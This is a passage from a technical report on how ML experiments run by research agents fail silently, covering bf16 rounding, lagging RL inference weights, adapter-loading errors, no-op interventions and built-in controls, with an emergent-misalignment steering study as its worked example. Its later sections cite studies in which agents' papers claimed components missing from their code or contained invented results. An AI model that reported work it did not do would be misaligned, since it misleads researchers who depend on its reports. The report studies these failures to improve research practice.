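In bf16, a weight of 0.02 is stored as 0.020020. If the optimizer adds 0.00001, the exact result is 0.020030, which rounds back to 0.020020. The same thing happens at every later step of that size, so the weight is unchanged after 1,000 steps. In fp32, the usual 32-bit format, those steps would have increased it by 0.01, or half its size.

The usual solution is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32 and use bf16 only for the computation. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, checked 12 codebases for training vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and instructions. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in bf16 with no fp32 copy. Five of the nine trained LoRA adapters, and two of those five also trained a bf16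 action head, the part of the model that outputs the robot's movements. The five used high learning rates, and adapter updates of that size survive rounding to bf16.

Adapters are also safer because bf16 values are closer together near zero. Rounding to the nearest value removes any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, so the same update can change a small weight but not a large one. For example, an update of 0.00001 can't change any weight larger than about 0.004.

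Singh trained two robot models with and without an fp32 copy and measured how often they completed simulated tasks:

| Model and learning rate | Mostly bf16 weights | With an fp32 copy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, $10^{-4}$ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, $10^{-5}$ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The problem was hard to see in the loss. At the lower learning rate, π0.5 reached a loss of 0.25 without the copy and 0.19 with it, but the success rates were 5.1% and 80.9%. An agent comparing learning rates in bf16 might wrongly conclude that the model can't learn the task at a low learning rate.

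A calculation from the learning rate alone also underestimated how many weights would stay unchanged. Singh estimated 12% for steps the size of SmolVLA's default rate, but most of Adam's steps are smaller than that. When Singh compared the weights before and after single steps in runs entirely in bf16, 79% to 99% of the updates had not changed the weights. With the fp32 copy, at most 0.2% of the weights stayed the same.

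These results don't rule out bf16 training. Singh compared the two methods at the same learning rate. Losing small updates acts partly like lowering that rate, so raising it for bf16 might close some of the gap. The runs were also short, and at the low rates even the models with the fp32 copy were undertrained. When SmolVLA replanned every 10 actions instead of every 50, the gap at its default learning rate shrank from 10.2 to 4.2 percentage points.

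The evidence for language models is mixed. Singh cites one study that found pure bf16 adequate for continued pretraining, and another in which an fp32 copy raised a score from 0.143 to 0.187 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in models whose main weights can be only −1, 0 or 1 when they run. Training changes a finer hidden number behind each of these weights. When the hidden numbers were in bf16, fine-tuning a model called Falcon-E changed only one of the weights, and under strict scoring the model got exactly the same questions right as the base model. The paper also found that even when training works, exporting the model to bf16 can reverse most of the changes.

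Singh also found that SmolVLA accepted `--policy.dtype=float32` but the flag had no effect, like the dead settings earlier in the report. As a result, 96.6 million of the model's 99.9 million trainable weights stayed in bf16. Singh had marked this default as safe after reading the code and found the mistake only by building the training setup. To check the precision, the agent should print `p.dtype` for the trainable parameters just before it creates the optimizer.

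If an fp32 copy takes too much memory, the program can use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. In the example near 0.02, each update would have about an 8% chance of moving the weight up by a full gap, so the average movement is correct. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between stochastic rounding and fp32 weights in a fine-tuning experiment.

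*PocketRL* (2026) instead stores the rounding error in four extra bits per weight and adds it to the next update. The 0.00001 updates would then move the weight at about the seventh step, when their sum passes half the gap.

### When the model that answers lags behind training

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored answers, so the program has to copy the new weights to the inference engine throughout the run. If it never does, the engine keeps generating answers from the original model, even though the optimizer's weights and the training log still change.

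Even if a program copies the weights after every step, very little of each update may reach the engine. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, studied the common setup where the optimizer has fp32 weights and the engine has a bf16 copy. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the engine's weights changed at each step. The engine's model was 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer's.

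*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small changes accumulate in the fp32 weights and take effect only once they cross a rounding boundary, whereas training purely in bf16 discards them permanently.

The delay is long enough to ruin a pilot experiment. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy in Gao and Gao's ordinary run rose from 0.12 at the start to 0.15 at step 9 and 0.22 at step 19. When they used stochastic rounding for the engine's copy of the weights and computed the loss on that copy, accuracy was 0.51 at step 9 and 0.79 at step 19. An agent that tested each idea for 20 steps would probably have rejected this one in the ordinary setup.

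How much this matters in a full run depends on the task. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that bf16 runs started more slowly on mathematics tests but usually caught up. On another kind of puzzle, Gao and Gao's ordinary runs collapsed to an average accuracy of 0.33, while runs with their method averaged 0.57. One of the four runs with their method also collapsed near the end.

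Training frameworks have a standard check that compares the probabilities the trainer and the engine give to the same tokens. It does not detect the lag here because both use weights rounded to bf16, so their probabilities agree. Gao and Gao measured a typical difference between the two of about 0.01 per token in log-probability, while the difference between the fp32 weights and the engine's copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

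The saved file can therefore contain a different model from the one that generated the answers in training. Gao and Gao report that the fp32 checkpoint can score 12 to 50 points below its bf16 copy. The agent should decide which copy the experiment is about and evaluate that one.

### Loading the trained weights

A successful training run can still end with an evaluation of the base model. With vLLM, enabling LoRA isn't enough, because each request also has to name the adapter:

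```python
engine = LLM(model=base_name, enable_lora=True)

engine.generate(questions)                      # base model
engine.generate(questions,
    lora_request=LoRARequest("honest", 1, path))
```

PEFT can cause similar mistakes. If a model already has an active adapter, `load_adapter` loads a second one without switching to it, so the program must also call `set_adapter`. The function `merge_and_unload` returns the merged model, and Hugging Face warns that the program has to assign the result to a variable and use it. The same applies to `unload`, which removes an adapter. If an agent calls `unload` to create a baseline but ignores the returned model, both conditions may include the adapter.

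Saved names can also fail to match. `torch.compile` puts `_orig_mod.` in front of a model's parameter names, and a program that saves the compiled model normally saves those names too. Loading the file into an ordinary model should raise an error. With `strict=False`, PyTorch skips every name that doesn't match:

```python
result = model.load_state_dict(saved, strict=False)
print(result.missing_keys, result.unexpected_keys)
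```

If the program doesn't inspect these two lists, the model may keep all its old weights. In that case, a new LoRA adapter's $B$ is still zero, so the "trained" model is identical to the base model.

Merging and compressing the weights can also remove part of the training. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compared the trained LoRA update $sBA$ with the change that remained in the served weights of two 120-billion-parameter models. One model was in bf16, and the other was compressed using several formats, some with only four bits per weight. The cosine similarity between the update and the remaining change, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.12 for the compressed model and roughly twice that for the bf16 model.

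The compressed model's shared experts, which process every token, were in the four-bit format and did not change. In the bf16 model, the shared experts accounted for 43% of the total change. The two models had similar total changes but different gains on benchmarks. That fits the idea that the location of a change matters, although a comparison of only two models can't separate this effect from their other differences. An agent can avoid losing changes in the merge by serving the adapter separately, if the engine supports it.

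### Checking the weights, the loss and the loaded model

| Fault | Change in weights | Loss on one repeated batch | Evaluated model's logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bypasses all the adapters | None | Flat, or an error | Same as base |
| Adapters miss the experts | None in the experts | Falls | Differ from base |
| Rounding removes the updates | In very few weights | Flat or slow | Same as base, or close |
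| Evaluation loads the wrong weights | Normal | Falls | Same as base or an older version |
| Penalty has no gradient | Normal | Falls | Differ from base |

**Measure the change in each group of weights.** The agent copies the weights before training and compares them afterwards, with separate totals for attention, experts and other groups:

```python
start = {n: p.detach().cpu().clone()
         for n, p in model.named_parameters()}
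train(model)

size, changed, count = Counter(), Counter(), Counter()
for n, p in model.named_parameters():
    now = p.detach().cpu()
    g = group(n)
    size[g] += (now.float() - start[n].float()).pow(2).sum().item()
    changed[g] += (now != start[n]).sum().item()
    count[g] += now.numel()

for g in count:
    print(g, size[g] ** 0.5, changed[g] / count[g])
```

The first number is the length of the difference between the weights before and after training. It is better than the difference between their lengths, because a set of weights can change direction and keep the same length. The second is the share of weights that changed. To check for rounding, the agent should compare the weights across a single step at the real learning rate, as Singh did. A low share in bf16 isn't always a fault. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap* found that most weights stayed the same through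 the first few steps in both formats it compared, and the models learned in both.

Weights can also change without the model learning anything. If a LoRA adapter's gradient is zero rather than missing, weight decay still shrinks $A$, but $B$ remains zero, so the model doesn't change. The agent should therefore measure $sBA$ as well as the separate matrices.

**One check is to train on a single batch until the model memorises it.** The agent repeats the same eight examples for a few hundred steps with dropout off and, for an image model, the same noise each time. A working setup should bring the loss close to zero. If every adapter were bypassed and nothing else were training, the loss would stay flat, which is much easier to interpret than the noisy loss of a normal run.

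This test often uses a high learning rate to save time, which can hide a rounding problem. If the real run will use $10^{-5}$ and the test uses $10^{-3}$, the test's updates are about a hundred times larger and may survive rounding when the real ones don't. Attention adapters alone may also be able to memorise eight examples, so a low loss doesn't show that the experts are training.

None of the columns in the table reveals a penalty that has no gradient, because everything else trains normally. The agent can test for this by multiplying the penalty by 1,000, as in the extreme-value test from the section on settings, and training again with the same random seed and batches. If the final weights are identical to those from the first run, the penalty isn't contributing to training.

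After saving the trained weights, the agent loads them in the program that will run the evaluation and computes logits on a few fixed prompts. These should differ from the base model's logits by more than the usual variation between runs, and they should be close to the logits of the trained model still in memory. Without the second comparison, an older checkpoint would pass, because it also differs from the base model.

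The memorised batch can also test the loading step. If one of its examples pairs a made-up question with a made-up answer, such as a code word for a town that doesn't exist, the base model has almost no chance of guessing the answer. The agent saves the model that memorised the batch, loads it exactly as it will load the real one and asks the question. If the model doesn't give the made-up answer, the agent can compare the weights and logits at each earlier step to find where the training stopped having an effect.

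## Why a missing intervention gives a believable result

### Two identical conditions seldom score the same

An agent that compares a no-op with the baseline is measuring the same model twice. If the model samples its answers, the two scores will still usually differ. Suppose each condition has 200 answers, and the true rate of admitting ignorance is 30% in both. The standard error of one measured rate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

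$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 4.6 points. Roughly half the time, the two conditions differ by three points or more. They match exactly only about 4% of the time. A no-op therefore tends to produce a small, slightly untidy difference, just like a real experiment with a weak result.

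This calculation treats every answer as an independent draw with a 30% chance of being correct. If both conditions use the same questions and some questions are harder than others, the noise is slightly lower. For example, if half the questions have a 10% chance of being answered correctly and half have a 50% chance, the standard error is 4.1 points.

Asking more questions doesn't reveal a no-op, because its scores have the same distribution as those from a working intervention that has no effect. With 20,000 answers per condition, the standard error falls to about half a point, and the agent could report with some confidence that steering changes the rate by less than one point. That estimate would be accurate for the program that ran, but the program applied no steering.

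Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so two runs of the same computation should give the same text. If all 200 "steered" answers match the baseline word for word, the intervention probably didn't run, though it may have run but been too weak to change which token had the highest logit. An agent that saves only the scores can't tell whether the answers match, because different answers can earn the same score.

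Even with greedy decoding, a no-op run can give a few answers that differ from the baseline. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In bf16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes the errors far smaller, but the order can change with the batch size or from one run to the next. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. An agent might take the changed answers as proof that its hook ran, so it needs to compare them with the changes between two baseline runs.

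Agents met the same kind of variation during training in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 test of 18 models by the AI company Prime Intellect. They had to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, they also found that repeating a recipe with the same random seed changed the loss, because GPUs are not deterministic.

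Results varied much less within a seed than between seeds, so several models began comparing recipes on the same seed. This let them detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute. It also makes it easier to spot an intervention that never took effect, because its loss should differ from the baseline's by no more than a rerun's would.

### How a no-op becomes an improvement

Suppose an agent tests 20 settings, none of which reaches the code. It compares each with a separate baseline run and accepts any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false positive is

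$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An agent is more likely to compare all 20 settings with a single baseline run. That lowers the probability of at least one false positive to about 42%, but false positives tend to occur together because an unlucky baseline makes every setting look good. The average is still one false positive per 20 settings. With 200 answers per condition, a difference must reach about nine percentage points to pass the test, so a false positive won't look especially small.

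Picking the highest score can make a no-op look effective even without a significance test. If ten no-ops all have a true rate of 30%, the best will score about 35% on average, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best of 100 will score about 38% on average.

Many research agents work in a loop that keeps any change that beats the best score so far. One well-known example is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, describe as a minimal demonstration in which one agent repeatedly edits a training script and checks its score on validation data. If every edit were a no-op, the loop would still report progress. After $n$ edits there are $n + 1$ scores, including the baseline's, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The $n$th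 edit therefore sets a record with probability $1/(n+1)$. Over 40 edits, the expected number of records is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{41} \approx 3.3$$

Most of these records come early and are followed by a long plateau, as tends to happen in a real search. On the 200-answer test, the final "best" version would score about 37%. A linter that undoes an agent's edits, as in the overnight run described earlier, can fill a search with attempts like these.

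The number of records doesn't depend on how large the noise is. If scores were perfectly repeatable, a no-op would tie with the baseline and the loop could reject it. But tiny GPU differences break the tie, and half the time the no-op scores better.

A record score set by luck also makes the loop reject real improvements. Suppose a change raises the true rate from 30% to 33%. If the score to beat is 30%, the loop keeps the change about 82% of the time. If a no-op has already scored 35%, the loop keeps the change only about 27% of the time. Some loops avoid this by measuring the current version again before each comparison, but they then keep half of all no-ops.

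Prime Intellect required more evidence for a record. An agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, rather than 3.28. Prime Intellect estimated that a recipe would clear that margin by luck alone about once in a thousand tries. After combining changes, the stronger models also tested removing each one and dropped any that no longer helped. When a new normalisation made two mechanisms from an earlier record useless, one of these models, Kimi K3, deleted them. The same procedure would remove a no-op that had entered the recipe by luck.

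Another safeguard is to test the selected change on data not used to select it. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auto Research for Materials*, where agents searched for better ways to predict ten properties of materials. In each search, the agent could change only one part of the method, such as the input features or the prediction model. It saw scores from five-fold cross-validation, in which the program repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. The researchers then froze the best version from each search and scored it once on data the agents had never seen.

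For nine of the ten properties, the option that looked best during the search was also the best on the new data. Chance would have produced about 2.3 matches. The one mismatch came from the smallest test set (128 materials) among the properties predicted from crystal structure. Excluding one tie, 89.3% of all pairs of options kept their order. The new data also overturned one finding. A change to how the program represented materials had shown an average gain of 1.4% in the search, but it increased the error by 3.0% on the new data.

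These results are reassuring about searches with large effects. One of the selected changes cut the prediction error by 17.4%, which is hard to attribute to luck. Small gains are less certain. The best change to the training data improved results by an average of 0.2% and helped on three of four properties. If each property were a coin toss, a change with no effect would appear to help on at least three of the four 31% of the time.

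If a no-op won by scoring a lucky 35%, its expected score on fresh questions is only 30%. It will still beat the baseline about half the time, so the agent should require a margin, as Prime Intellect did. If the change fails this test, the agent learns that the improvement wasn't real, but not whether the code ran.

### Why a partial intervention looks like a weak one

An intervention may reach only a share $s$ of the test questions. If its true effect on those questions is $\Delta$, and the others stay as they were, the measured effect is

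$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = s\Delta + (1 - s) \times 0 = s\Delta$$

This formula applies to the hook that steered only one question in each batch of eight. The dilution also makes the effect much harder to detect, as the table below shows for a true effect of 16 percentage points (from 30% to 46%) with 200 answers per condition.

| Share of questions treated | Expected measured effect | Chance of a significant result |
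|---|---|---|
| All | 16 points | 92% |
| One half | 8 points | 40% |
| One quarter | 4 points | 14% |
| One eighth | 2 points | 7% |

In the last row, the experiment is hardly more likely to find an effect than a no-op is to produce a false positive. The number of answers needed grows roughly with $1/s^2$. For an 80% chance of detection, the full effect requires about 140 answers per condition, while the two-point version requires about 8,400. An agent that collected all 8,400 would probably report a small but reliable effect of steering, and every rerun of the same code would reproduce it.

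If the agent knows the share of questions that were treated, it can divide the measured effect by that share, but this scales up the standard error too. A measured effect of 2 points with a standard error of 4.6 becomes 16 points with a standard error of 37. Comparing the answers to only the 25 treated questions with the baseline's answers to the same questions is more precise, with a standard error of about 14 points.

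The formula assumes that the treated questions resemble the rest. If a hook works only on long prompts, and steering matters most on long prompts, the measured effect will be larger than the formula predicts. The formula also doesn't apply when the intervention reaches only some of the tokens in a question or some of the weights. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, steering a single token often kept much of the effect.

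### Why a null result seldom raises suspicion

A null result from a steering experiment is believable because steering often fails even when the code works. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models. One method builds a function vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples of a task. Adding the vector is supposed to make the model perform the task without the examples.

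In just 20% of the combinations of model and task, function vectors with the default settings reached 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples gave. Searching over the vector's strength and the number of attention heads raised that share to 52%. In nearly a third of the combinations, a researcher using the default settings would have underrated a method that could work. The 52% figure is somewhat inflated because it takes the best result from many settings on just 50 test words, but the gap is large.

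Another of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer. On four of the ten models tested, the scores with and without DoLa agreed to two decimal places on all three measures of truthfulness. Mistral 7B, for instance, scored 0.32, 0.48 and 0.24 both ways, which is also what it would have scored if DoLa had never been applied.

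In this case there are reasons to accept the null result. DoLa changed the scores of other models in the same experiment, and Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause inside several models and found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers begin to rise at the same layer, which leaves DoLa little useful contrast. But a reader who saw only the scores couldn't have ruled out a coding error that affected just those four models.

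Even when the steering hook runs every time, the average change can also be close to zero if steering helps on some questions and hurts on others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in one model and counted the "anti-steerable" samples, on which steering pushed the model away from the intended answer.

Ablations often have little effect too, because models tend to store information in more than one place, as Jiang's retrained probes showed. Most changes in an automated search also achieve little. In the materials study by Ning and colleagues, only 131 of 699 scored attempts improved on the version they started from, so a few changes that never took effect would not stand out among the other 568.

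A null result can be explained in several ways without suspecting a missing intervention. The behaviour may have no single direction, the component may be redundant, or the idea may be one of the many that don't help. *The Life of a Negative Result*, an essay about the Prime Intellect runs, points out that a wrong idea, a bug, noise and unsuitable settings all appear as the same drop in the numbers. A missing intervention is even harder to notice because the numbers don't drop.

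Researchers tend to accept results they expect and search surprising ones for mistakes, a habit Nuzzo (2015) describes in *Fooling Ourselves*. Part of the evidence comes from Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), who followed discussions of 165 experiments in three molecular-biology laboratories. In 88% of the cases where a result didn't match expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment. They gave little or no scrutiny to results that matched.

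The statistician Andrew Gelman told Nuzzo that he had reversed the sign of a variable in a paper on voting. The error remained for five years, until an undergraduate tried to replicate the work. Gelman explained that coding errors often give ridiculous results, which lead researchers to check their code, but his results had "seemed perfectly reasonable".

This habit offers some protection when a researcher hopes for an effect, because a disappointing null result looks like a mistake and the researcher searches for the bug. The danger is greater when the researcher expects or wants a null. For example, a control condition may be supposed to do nothing, as with Nadaf's random ablations, where a missing hook would have given the expected result. Similarly, a developer testing whether a new training method harms a model's safety may be relieved to find no difference.

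These studies of people don't establish that research agents have the same habit. Some agents in the Prime Intellect runs made nearly the opposite mistake, rejecting an idea when the experiment was at fault. Prime Intellect reports that weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed and treated their own crashes as evidence against the ideas. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a form of normalisation because of scaling bugs it had introduced.

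Reviewers may not look for such faults either. Zhang and colleagues had three agents write 117 computer-science papers, then collected reviews from an AI system that saw only the manuscript and from agents that could also inspect the code and logs. Both kinds of reviewer credited papers for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. Zhang and colleagues report that the manuscript-only system gave this credit without checking whether the experiment was sound. A paper could therefore earn it by honestly reporting a null result from an intervention that never ran.

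Human publishing has the reverse bias. Nuzzo's article describes a research culture that rewards statistically significant results, so a laboratory may never share a null result, and then nobody outside it can find the bug.

### How many null results come from no-ops?

The answer depends on how often interventions go missing, which nobody seems to have measured. An example with invented rates shows how the calculation works. Suppose that 10% of conditions are no-ops and that half of the hypotheses are true. When a hypothesis is true and the intervention runs, the experiment detects the effect 80% of the time. (This is its power.) When there is nothing to detect, it gives a false positive 5% of the time. Out of 2,000 conditions:

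| | Conditions | Significant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Intervention ran, hypothesis true | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| Intervention ran, hypothesis false | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 2,000 | 775 | 1,225 |

No-ops make up 15.5% of the null results (190 of 1,225) but only 1.3% of the significant ones. An agent with limited time to look for missing interventions would therefore find far more of them by checking its null results.

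The no-ops also make true hypotheses look false. Half of the 190 no-ops that gave a null result, or 95, tested a true hypothesis. The working experiments missed another 180 real effects, so 275 null results would mislead the researcher, and more than a third of them come from no-ops.

For other rates, let $q$ be the share of no-ops, $t$ the share of true hypotheses and $w$ the power. The probability that a null came from a no-op is

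$$\frac{0.95\,q}{0.95\,q + (1-q)\,[\,t(1-w) + 0.95(1-t)\,]}$$

| Share of no-ops | Share of true hypotheses | Nulls that come from no-ops |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 28% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% |

The fourth row is useful in practice because the better the reasons to expect an effect, the more strongly a null result suggests a fault in the experiment. The scientists who blamed their methods for surprising results were therefore not unreasonable, but they should have checked the expected results too.

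The researcher chooses the 5% threshold, but the other inputs are assumptions. A power of 80% is a common target when planning a study, and many experiments fall short of it. The shares of no-ops and true hypotheses are guesses. The calculation also assumes that tests of true and false hypotheses are equally likely to result in a no-op. This could be wrong if, for instance, the more promising ideas need more complicated code.

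Two studies of research agents come closest to giving a base rate. Zhang and colleagues checked 117 papers for mismatches between plan and execution, such as a baseline missing from the code or an ablation that the agent specified but never ran.

| Agent | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 33.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 20.5% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 17.9% |

These percentages don't measure no-ops. A no-op produces a normal-looking score, unlike an ablation that the agent never ran, which has no score. The code for a no-op can also appear to match the plan, so a reviewer who compares the two may miss it. The percentages also count papers rather than conditions, and the agents planned about ten experiments per paper. Zhang and colleagues have a closer category, for papers that claim components missing from the code or report settings that differ from the configuration,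 but they group it with invented results.

The other study, *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025), tested whether agents could extend published research. Experts wrote 12 tasks that required changes to existing code, and compared each agent's results with those from their own solution. The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote code that ran without errors in 68% of runs and gave the right result in 33%, so about half of the runs that finished had wrong results.

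Wrong results have many causes besides an intervention that never takes effect. Edwards and colleagues found about two logic errors for every wrong value, such as an incorrect hyperparameter or file path, in code from the two best agents. Some of the harder bugs came from unrequested edits, including extra exception handling, and these often caused silent failures. Edwards and colleagues don't report how many of the faulty programs left the computation unchanged. They also prevented the agents from running Python, so agents that can run their code might catch more of these mistakes.

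Both studies used models that newer ones now outperform, but better models don't necessarily make silent errors rarer. The number of runs that finished with a wrong result rose from 6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 24 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of the increase probably comes from code that would once have crashed but now runs to the end. To measure the rate of no-ops directly, someone would have to check a random sample of finished experiments for whether each intervention changed the computation.

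## Building the checks into the experiment

An experiment can include tests that show whether its own intervention took effect. Other fields have long worked this way.

Psychologists use manipulation checks to find out whether an intervention took effect. Suppose a psychologist shows half of the participants a frightening film to test whether anxiety makes people more cautious. The psychologist also asks everyone how anxious they feel. If the two groups are equally calm, finding them equally cautious is little evidence about whether anxiety affects caution.

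When a laboratory tests blood samples for a virus, it also tests a positive control, which is a sample known to contain the virus. If the control comes back negative, the other negative results cannot be trusted, because the test may have stopped working.

Manipulation checks prevent what *Avoiding Type III Error in Program Evaluation* (Dobson and Cook, 1980) calls a "type III error", which is judging a social programme that wasn't delivered as planned. The name follows the statistical terms type I error (a false positive) and type II error (a missed effect). An evaluator might conclude, for instance, that job training doesn't help people find work when most of the people enrolled never received any training. An experimenter who draws a conclusion from a no-op makes the same mistake, but it is easier to avoid, because tracking the delivery of job training takes interviews and records, while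 code can measure exactly how far an intervention moved an activation.

An experiment needs both a manipulation check and a positive control, because a manipulation check can pass when the scoring is broken, and a positive control can succeed when the intervention under test never runs.

### Five tests, in order

Take the experiment on steering a model to admit ignorance. The agent runs these tests in order, because an early failure makes the later results hard to interpret:

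| Test | Expected result | Likely meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero dose | Same logits as the baseline | The steering code changes something else as well |
| Very large dose | Logits change for every question | The intervention is a no-op or only partial |
| Doses in between | The effect forms a curve | The program ignores the dose, or the behaviour doesn't depend on the vector |
| Positive control | The known effect appears | The experiment could not have detected an effect |
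| Matched random vectors | A much smaller effect | Any disturbance of this size does the same |

At a dose of zero, the hook runs and adds zero to every number, so the logits should match the baseline's bit for bit, provided two baseline runs on the same batch also match each other. If the zero-dose logits don't match, the steered condition differs from the baseline in some way besides the steering. The steering script might load the weights in a different precision or format the prompt differently, and either could create a false effect or hide a real one. For fine-tuning, the equivalent test is a learning rate of zero.

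In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered models that had to choose between calling a tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. They accept a claim that steering repaired a type of error only if the result meets ten conditions, one of which is that the zero-dose run reproduces the baseline exactly. Their program also measures the length of the vector it added and compares it with the intended length.

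A hook that never runs also passes the zero-dose test, so the agent next tries a dose large enough to ruin the text, such as a vector with the same norm as the activation. This takes one pass over a real batch. If the logits for any question stay the same, the agent should stop and look for the fault.

The intermediate doses test whether the program uses the number it was given. For small doses, doubling the dose should roughly double the change in the logits. If 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same change, the program may be treating the dose as an on-off switch. Behaviour usually changes less regularly, staying flat at first, then rising, then collapsing as the text breaks down. If the logits change steadily but the behaviour doesn't change at any dose that leaves the text readable, the intervention is taking effect and the behaviour may not depend on the vector.

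The experiment needs two positive controls. The first tests the questions and the scoring. An instruction to admit ignorance when unsure should raise the rate at which the model does so, and if it doesn't, steering probably couldn't have raised it either. The second tests the steering code, which the instruction doesn't use. The agent should run a vector with a known effect, such as one that makes the model refuse requests, through the same code. Neither control shows that the experiment can detect a small effect. Even if the instruction raises the rate by 50 percentage points, the experiment might still miss a rise of three.

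The random vectors have a different purpose. When the experiment finds an effect, they show whether it comes from the chosen vector or simply from disturbing the model.

### The persona-subspace study as a worked example

Nadaf's study of emergent misalignment includes most of this protocol. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the complete evaluation on an already misaligned model published by other researchers, and 27.9% of its answers counted as misaligned. If the figure had been below 15%, Nadaf would not have started fine-tuning, because the evaluation could not have registered a large reduction.

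Nadaf also checked that the activations projected strongly enough onto the reckless-speaker directions for ablation to change them noticeably. If their typical projection onto every direction had been below 5% of their typical size, ablation would have changed them very little, and injection would have become the main experiment. This threshold is about three and a half times the projection expected for a random direction, but the rule is lenient because one direction at one layer is enough to pass it.

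Right after the first optimizer step, the program checked for hooks that had not run, so a missing hook would have wasted one training step instead of a whole run.

Removing the directions throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Each rate comes from 2,100 answers over three training runs. Nadaf took the hooks off before this evaluation, so the scores reflect what the models had learned. The drop to zero is good evidence that the hooks worked in the main condition. The hook count matters mainly for the random condition, because hooks that never ran would also have left the rate nearly unchanged.

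The injection experiment has a better random control. Nadaf added either the chosen vector or a random vector of the same length to a model without any fine-tuning:

| Dose | Misaligned, chosen vector | Misaligned, random vector | Coherent, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 86.9% |
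| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Up to a dose of 0.30, the random vector's results look just like those of a hook that never ran. At 0.50 some answers become incoherent, and at 0.75 all of them do, which shows that the vector was reaching the model and makes the zeros at lower doses informative. The random ablation has no dose to increase, so it provides no such evidence. An agent could get some by ablating more and more random directions until the model's answers get worse.

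Nadaf chose the range up to 0.30 before the run, which matters because the curve reverses above 0.30. Few answers at 0.50 were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned.

The lowest dose was 0.10, so this experiment had no zero-dose test. However, the model gave no misaligned answers at that dose, and the unedited model gave none in a separate set of 400, so a large side effect of the steering code is unlikely.

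### Defending a null result

When Nadaf filtered the directions out of the weight updates instead, the rate barely moved (26.6%, against 26.7% without the filter).

The main defence of this null result is the log of how much of each applied update lay along the filtered directions, compared with the share expected by chance. The filter covered at most 12 of 5,120 directions, so chance alone would give at most about 0.23%.

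In another experiment in the study, Nadaf built a second set of directions from the weight changes in published misaligned models, then prevented a new fine-tuning run from using them. Without this constraint, 17.1% of the weight change (measured by its squared size) lay along those directions. With it, the share was 0.08%, below the 0.16% expected by chance. Yet misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, a difference that could be chance with about 700 answers in each condition. The small drop can't be explained by a partial intervention, because the constraint removed almost all of the weight change along those directions.

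The filter experiment is harder to interpret because the filter may have had little to remove. In the published misaligned models, the component along the reckless-speaker directions made up only about 0.3% of the total weight change. If the same was true of the new runs, the null result means that training hardly moves the weights along these directions, which is close to Nadaf's own reading. The result would not show that blocking a large movement has no effect.

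The opposite filter, which kept only the part of each update along the directions, serves as a positive control because it cut the rate to 11.5%. But the model also learned its training task less well, giving the intended kind of bad advice on 51% of questions about its training subject, compared with 80% without a filter. The lower rate may therefore partly reflect weaker training, and it doesn't show that removing the same directions should have made a difference.

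These results all come from one model of one size, fine-tuned with adapters. Nadaf drew the random subspace for the ablation control only once, so the three training runs show how much results vary between training runs but not between random subspaces. The random subspace also wasn't matched to the tested one for how heavily the model uses it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing these particular directions from the effect of removing any heavily used directions.

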